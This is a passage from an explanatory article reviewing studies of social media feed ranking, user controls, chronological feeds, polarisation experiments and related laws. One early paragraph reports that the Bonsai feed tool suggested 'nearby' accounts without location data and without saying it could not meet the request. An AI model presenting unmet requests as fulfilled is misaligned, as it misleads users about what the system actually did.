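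Fourteen of the 15 participants were academics and the study had no comparison group, so those proportions are weak evidence about the general public. If anything, most people would probably put in less effort than this group. One participant described time as "both what I gain, but also what I would need to put in".

Some wishes were hard to put into words. One participant wanted fewer posts that promoted tools but couldn't explain how these differed from other posts. Another couldn't describe their own sense of humour. A third asked for people who lived nearby. Bonsai had no data on where anyone lived, but it suggested accounts anyway without indicating that it couldn't meet the request.

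Bonsai's feeds also made mistakes when the requests were clear. Seven people each checked 60 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against the written instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and said Bonsai should have excluded another 7%.

One participant explained that with Bonsai they could like or reply to a post without worrying that they would see more posts like it. A user could reply angrily to the bus complaint without changing their instructions.

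### Choosing values instead of topics

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, the same scale that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value. Each slider runs from −1, for less of a value, to 1, for more of it, and the system adds up the results:

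score = Σ (slider setting × value score)

Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5. A post about volunteers delivering meals, with 5 for caring and 0 for power, scores 5. A post in which a politician boasts about a donation, with 4 for each, scores 4 − 2 = 2.

The model's labels are about as reliable as a person's. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, its scores differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for an individual rater.

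In the first of two experiments, 141 people compared X's ranking of posts from their own feed with a ranking by one value important to them. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed a single slider recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one.

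People can see the sliders' effect, though less easily when several values are involved. The researchers asked only which feed matched the chosen values, so neither experiment shows that people preferred the new feeds.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the two orderings (0.06) for people who could use all 19 sliders. They take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But sorting the same posts alphabetically would probably give a correlation near zero too. A better test would be to ask people which of the two feeds they would rather use.

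The same group's slider settings correlated only moderately with their answers to a general questionnaire about their values (0.39 on average). Someone can care a great deal about tradition without wanting to read about it every day, so a general values questionnaire may be a poor substitute for asking people what they want in their feed.

### Reminders during scrolling

Even a well-chosen setting does little if people forget or never update it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) present a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that brings up users' preferences while they watch. Users list what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. When the extension cannot tell whether a video fits a preference, it asks the user. It may also suggest a new preference after the user dislikes a clip, and it periodically summarises what they have been watching.

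Compass removes videos that the user wants to avoid and can insert ones they asked for. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "see more" preference, it also fakes user activity by finding matching videos, then playing and liking them in a background tab. YouTube's algorithm then learns from actions that follow the user's instructions instead of their impulses.

The researchers recruited 15 people to test Compass, mainly through personal connections at a university. They alternately assigned participants to Compass (eight people) or a simpler version (seven), which offered no prompts and adjusted the feed only when the user added a preference or pressed a button. Each participant had up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

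| Average per participant | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Refinements to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated behaviour | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All four differences are statistically significant despite the small sample. People with the simpler version pressed the button to realign their feeds less than twice each on average, and one forgot the extension existed.

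The results don't show how much reflection helped. Compass simulated behaviour almost four times as often as the simpler version did, and only Compass inserted videos directly, so it might have achieved most of the improvement without asking anyone to reflect. The share of matching videos also depends on how broad a preference is, and Compass users refined their preferences far more often. If someone who asked for science facts later adds history, more videos will count as matches.

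The gap also narrowed over time, because feeds with the simpler version started much lower and improved faster. Compass users reported feeling more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions for content that users wanted to avoid.

### Requests that narrow the feed

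A feed that follows instructions closely can leave out whatever the user disagrees with. One Bonsai participant asked for trustworthy, neutral sources, then added that a little liberal bias was fine but conservative outlets were not. Another felt bad about writing such rules, even though they thought their ordinary behaviour was already creating an echo chamber. Unlike a list of past clicks, an explicit rule at least lets users see what they are excluding.

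Compass did not make feeds significantly less varied, as measured by how different the videos were from one another. But a feed can be varied in this sense and still contain nothing that challenges the viewer. Most participants also asked for particular subjects, such as restaurants or football, and few of those requests would have affected the range of opinions they saw.

Instructions can also broaden a feed. For example, Carroll and colleagues describe a user who asks for respectful posts from people with a different perspective. None of these experiments measured how often people make such requests. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, sorting by stated preference gave users more political tweets from their own side, so most people may not ask for disagreement unless prompted.

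### The controls on Instagram, Facebook and other platforms

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" starts with a list of the user's likely interests, generated by Meta's AI. According to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, users can remove topics, add new ones and say what they want to see less of, but they can't ask for fewer ads. They can also tap a topic to see examples of the videos it covers, as Social Media Today reported when the feature opened to all English-speaking users. The examples help clarify vague labels such as "fitness", which could mean running advice or before-and-after photos.

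On 13 October 2026, Meta announced a version for Facebook. Users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, summarised the announcement in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026). Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, and that it combines users' instructions with the signals it already uses. In the formula above, the request gets a weight, but users don't know how large it is.

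Threads, another Meta service, lets people make requests to its algorithm in a public post, and each request lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not explain how it weighs these requests against other signals, or what happens when two of them conflict. TikTok offers keyword filters and topic controls, but says the topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

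There seem to be no public independent tests of the new Instagram and Facebook controls yet, or public figures on how many people use them. The evidence on older controls is discouraging. Carroll and colleagues cite industry research that found people rarely use them, and a study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that found they often don't work. Barua and colleagues cite research in which negative feedback had a limited effect on YouTube's recommendations.

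Users' experiences with feed controls vary. One Bonsai participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts, but found that pressing "not interested" on Twitter worked well. Neither experience is a proper test of the controls, because a topic may fade or return for other reasons.

Typing a request is easier than writing keyword rules, so language models may lead more people to use these controls. Even so, Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of people on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. Trattner argues that controls cannot replace safe defaults, since many people never open the settings.

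### When clicks contradict an instruction

Trattner imagines someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks, this person reads everything about it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. The person can tell the platform to stop, but may still click on an alarming headline a few days later, and Trattner asks what should happen then.

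If an instruction is only one term in a sum, clicks can outweigh it. In the garden example with a weight of 0.05, the garden photo led by 0.103 to 0.089. Suppose the user then replies to a few complaints, and the model raises its estimated chance of a reply from 3% to 3.5%. The complaint's score rises to 0.114, which puts it back in first place even though the user has not withdrawn the request and the platform has not changed its weight.

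Trattner proposes that when a user removes or pauses a topic, the instruction should hold for a stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Platforms should let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and explain what they will see instead. If a user asks only to "show less" of a topic, the platform could still adapt to their behaviour, provided users know that it will.

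There is a good case for treating exclusions this strictly. People often ask to stop seeing a topic because they expect to click on it if it appears. If the next click cancels the request, the control fails when they need it. A lasting exclusion also takes less foresight than training the algorithm. In Shirali's model, users have to keep turning down tempting items until the system learns, whereas an exclusion takes one decision.

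The case is weaker for requests to see more of something. If a user asks for long history documentaries and skips every one, the user may have been describing the person they would like to be, or the platform may have picked bad documentaries. Skipping is useful evidence in both cases, and users would soon tire of a feed that ignored it.

Aiming for users' ideal selves may still be worthwhile. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 participants, who felt their time was better spent when recommendations followed their ideals. They also said they were more likely to use the service again. People don't always do what they say they will, so it remains unclear whether they would stick with such recommendations for months.

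When clicks pull the feed away from a "see more" preference, the Compass extension pushes it back towards the preference. It also prompts users from time to time to confirm that the preference still holds, which helps keep outdated preferences from shaping the feed after users lose interest. Threads avoids that problem because requests expire after three days, but the user in Trattner's example would have to keep renewing the request.

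Trattner explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main factors in their recommendations and the ways users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that isn't based on profiling. Neither rule sets how long a user's instruction must last. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

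Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears compared with a suitable baseline. A baseline is needed because interest in most news stories fades anyway. Auditors could give pairs of simulated users the same history, have one user in each pair exclude a topic, and then have both click on the same few related posts. If the topic then appeared just as often for both, the instruction would have had no lasting effect.

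## What happens to use and satisfaction when the ranking changes

Ratings and settings show what people say they want, but not how they would behave after weeks or months with a different feed. To learn that, researchers have to change the ranking while people are using it. Several teams have done this since 2020, most of them to test whether another ranking would be better for society, usually by making Americans less hostile to the other political party. A ranking can do that without giving users more of what they want.

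### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to put some Facebook and Instagram users on a reverse-chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, report that people engaged less with the chronological feed, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The ranked feed they compared it with was not entirely typical. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not account for them.

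Gauthier and colleagues ran the X experiment that Dolan reported. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who finished. About three-quarters of the participants had started on the ranked feed, X's default. The rest had already switched to the chronological one.

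People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked feed engaged more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.14 standard deviations (SD). People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological feed engaged 0.06 SD less than those who stayed on the ranked feed, but this difference could be due to chance. These figures come from survey answers about X use, not from X's logs. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

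The first group is more interesting because its members had chosen a chronological feed and then used X more without it. If behaviour reveals preference, they had picked the wrong setting. But they may have chosen the chronological feed to limit their use, in which case the ranked feed led them to use X more than they wanted. The researchers asked how satisfied people were with their lives, which is too broad a question to distinguish between these explanations.

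The experiment also shows why a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. People who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

### Instagram's warning

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made the strongest recent claim for engagement-based ranking. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told an Australian press briefing in September that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said this happens because companies, brands and publishers flood the feed.

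Guess and colleagues found that people on Facebook and Instagram engaged less when their feed was chronological. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations wrote 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in ranked ones. Some users presumably want that much news, but someone who opens Instagram to see friends' photos might not.

The 50% figure is harder to judge because "as much as" suggests it is the largest fall Instagram has seen, which could be for one country, one kind of user or one type of engagement. The average fall might be much smaller.

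The claim about satisfaction matters more. A fall in use could mean that people have stopped scrolling past the point where they wanted to stop, or that they can no longer find anything good. If they are also less satisfied, the second explanation becomes more likely. But Instagram does not appear to have published the data, and the result depends on several choices:

- Users who choose a chronological feed may differ from users whom Instagram moves at random.
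- A survey in the first week would catch people before they had unfollowed the brands that clutter their feeds.
- Satisfaction scores depend on how the question is worded.

Constantin adds that Instagram helped to create the clutter, because its ranking rewarded professional accounts for posting a lot. If so, a test that moves only some users to a chronological feed would understate how good such a feed could become, since creators might post less if everyone switched. But they might also post more, because the easiest way to be seen in a purely chronological feed is to post again.

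Constantin also argues that Australian legislators want the outcome Mosseri warns of, because they regard time on the platform as the harm. That goes too far in the other direction, since a fall in engagement can't show whether users had wanted to spend that time there.

### What people tell pollsters

In 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones.

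Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian article on recent YouGov data, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. Liking what the algorithm picks could also lead people to spend more time on social media.

Age complicates both explanations. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds and 30% chronological ones, while older adults preferred chronological feeds by 57% to 16%. For age alone to explain the heaviest users' answers in the 2026 poll, between 70% and 80% of those users would have to be under 30, assuming each age group's preferences had not changed. That seems high, so age probably explains only part of the difference. The calculation is rough because opinions change. In March 2023, only 38% of adults under 30 had preferred an algorithmic system.

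The poll does not refute Mosseri, because respondents were giving an opinion about chronological feeds, which many of them may not have used for years. They may have been picturing a feed full of friends, when a real one would also show every post by every shop they had followed. Mosseri's satisfaction scores would be better evidence on that point if they come from people who had used both kinds of feed.

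Mosseri's claim does not refute the poll either. Someone can prefer a chronological feed because it has an end and still rate it lower on a given evening because it is dull. A fairer test would randomly assign people to each feed for a few months, then make everyone choose which to keep, with neither as the default. Researchers could ask about satisfaction before and after, and check a few months later whether people had kept their choice.

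### Pushing hostile posts down

A platform can also keep its ranking and change how it treats certain posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed before it appeared, and a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what people saw at the start.

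For a week, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feed the extension left alone. The researchers then asked how people felt about the opposing party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

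People also rated their mood in short surveys inside the feed. When the feed showed fewer hostile posts, they rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower, out of 100. The researchers found no such difference when they asked again after the experiment, so the effect was probably brief.

The reported effect on use differs between versions of the paper. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although most differences were towards less engagement with the calmer feed. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog reports that they engaged at slightly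 higher rates with the posts they saw. This could be because the remaining posts suited them better, or because they left sooner and didn't reach the weaker posts further down.

Piccardi and colleagues did not ask people whether they wanted the hostile posts. Some probably did, since the users in Milli and colleagues' study were fairly tolerant of attacks on their opponents. Hiding such attacks means judging what people ought to see, even if it may be good for democracy. Nearly three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X. That suggests few of them missed the posts, though it is hard to notice that posts have been hidden.

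### Five rankings for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested more rankings for much longer. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to a control group or to one of five rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X from autumn 2024 to February 2025.

The table shows the effects of each ranking. It includes effects on polarisation only if they were statistically significant, and the last column gives the direction of the estimate.

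| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, moral outrage and the like | −0.042 SD | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | Not significant | Up |
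| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that an AI model thinks both parties would value | Not significant | Down |
| Add News | Inserts news on topics that suit the user | −0.044 SD | Up |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, about a seventh of what researchers usually call a small effect. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees came entirely from extra warmth towards opponents, while part of the 1.5 came from people cooling towards their own side.

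The effect may also be partly due to chance. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, and the effect on polarisation was significant only at the 5% level. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, as was the result of the earlier experiment on X, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the share who dropped out did not differ detectably between the groups.

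The rankings lowered daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. Someone who used all three would spend about 15 seconds less a day on them. The increase on X surprised the researchers, because they expected any change to a feed built to hold attention to reduce use. They conclude that X's existing ranking was not keeping people on the platform for as long as it could.

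People may also have moved some of their time from Facebook and Reddit to X. The experiment changed all three feeds at once for each person, so we can't separate the effect of a better X feed from that of a worse Facebook feed. X may also have been optimising for something other than time spent. Its published formulas give most of their weight to actions such as replies, and a ranking that maximises replies doesn't necessarily maximise time.

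People also scored slightly lower on an index of their experiences (−0.038 SD). Most of the drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, where scores fell by more than 0.06 SD each. The index combines people's answers about whether they had a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw content that was "bad for the world". Someone who reads an accurate report about a war might well say yes to the last two and still be glad to have read it. The index is therefore some evidence about satisfaction, but it does not show whether people wanted the posts.

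Add News produced the largest estimated reduction in polarisation but also made people's reported experiences worse, so improving society can conflict with pleasing users. However, the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarisation by about as much, with no significant fall in the experience index. It only reordered posts already in the feed, while Add News brought in posts from accounts people had not followed.

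Diverse Approval came closest to ranking by what people want, since it chose posts that average Democrats and Republicans were predicted to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". But the predictions came from a language model, and the researchers did not systematically check them against real people's opinions. Diverse Approval was the only ranking that reduced time on X.

### A feed with fewer extreme voices

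Of these experiments, one on Bluesky came closest to asking people whether they liked the feed. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was reverse-chronological, and another was engagement-based and built to resemble those on X and Facebook. The researchers designed the third, which they call "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of the few extreme users who post a great deal.

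Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply mainly to outrage.

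After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Neither account gives the size of the difference. The university says the chronological feed also gave people a positive experience, but it reports higher enjoyment only for the diversified feed, which the researchers designed.

The result is encouraging, but the engagement-based feed was a weak baseline. A small research team built it for a platform with far less data than Meta or X has, so it was probably worse than their feeds at finding posts that people like. Bluesky's users also lean left, and their reaction to political posts after Donald Trump's victory may not be typical.

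The university's press release and Kellogg Insight describe the diversified feed differently. According to the release, the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, in which case the fall in toxic posts was built into the design. Kellogg Insight says that the feed only gave less weight to the loudest accounts and did not judge content. That would make the fall a more interesting finding, because it would mean that a platform could have a calmer feed without deciding which posts count as toxic.

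The feeds in the study made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone engaged with toxic or outraged posts. Brady's explanation is that small groups write most of these posts and supply most of the reactions to them, and the algorithm then spreads the posts to everyone else. A feed can therefore reflect other people's hasty clicks as well as its user's own.

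### Who pays for a calmer feed

Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and others have often said that users claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage less with them. A company may sincerely believe that this shows what users really want, but it would also have a strong financial reason to say so if it were false, because platforms that sell advertising earn more when people scroll for longer.

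Small losses matter to these companies. For someone who spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook, the 0.37-minute fall in Stray and colleagues' experiment would be a loss of 1.2%. Kuaishou's engineers reported a gain of about 0.04% in retention as a success. Time spent and retention are different measures, but these figures suggest that a loss that looks negligible to a researcher may look large to a company. The company also bears the whole loss, while the benefits of lower hostility are spread across society, including people who never use the platform.

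The conflict can be weaker over longer periods, as it was in Facebook's two-year test of quality scores. Brady argues that focusing narrowly on short-term engagement will bring diminishing returns. A company that believed this would have a selfish reason to rank differently, but it would have to accept lower engagement for many months before finding out whether it was right.

### Laws on ranking by behaviour

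Australia may remove some of that choice. In September 2026, its government was consulting on a Digital Duty of Care bill that would affect how platforms rank posts. Constantin says platforms would have to prompt users to turn algorithmic ranking off, but Hutchinson says users would have to opt into it.

The difference could determine how much the law achieves, because many people keep whatever setting they are given. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76% were on X's default feed, though some may have preferred it. If the default became chronological, many people would probably keep it without thinking about it. A prompt that gives both options equal prominence would make people decide, and their choices would be better evidence of what they want than their use of either default.

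The non-profiling option required by the EU's Digital Services Act is a milder measure, since users have to find it and switch to it. It also does not have to be chronological. A feed of the posts most popular with all users would arguably qualify, although it would still rank posts by behaviour and could favour whatever provokes a quick reaction.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, restrict feeds that use data about a minor to choose what to show, unless a parent consents. Both make exceptions for posts by accounts the minor has asked to see. A platform can therefore act on a minor's decision to follow an account, but needs a parent's consent to act on the fact that the minor watched a video to the end. This is close to the distinction between deliberate and automatic behaviour, though following an account can be as impulsive as watching a video.

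None of these laws requires platforms to find out whether users are better off afterwards. A government could arrange this cheaply by requiring platforms to introduce the new default or prompt on randomly chosen dates for different users, and to publish how use and satisfaction changed in each group. This would provide the kind of evidence that Mosseri's claim lacks.
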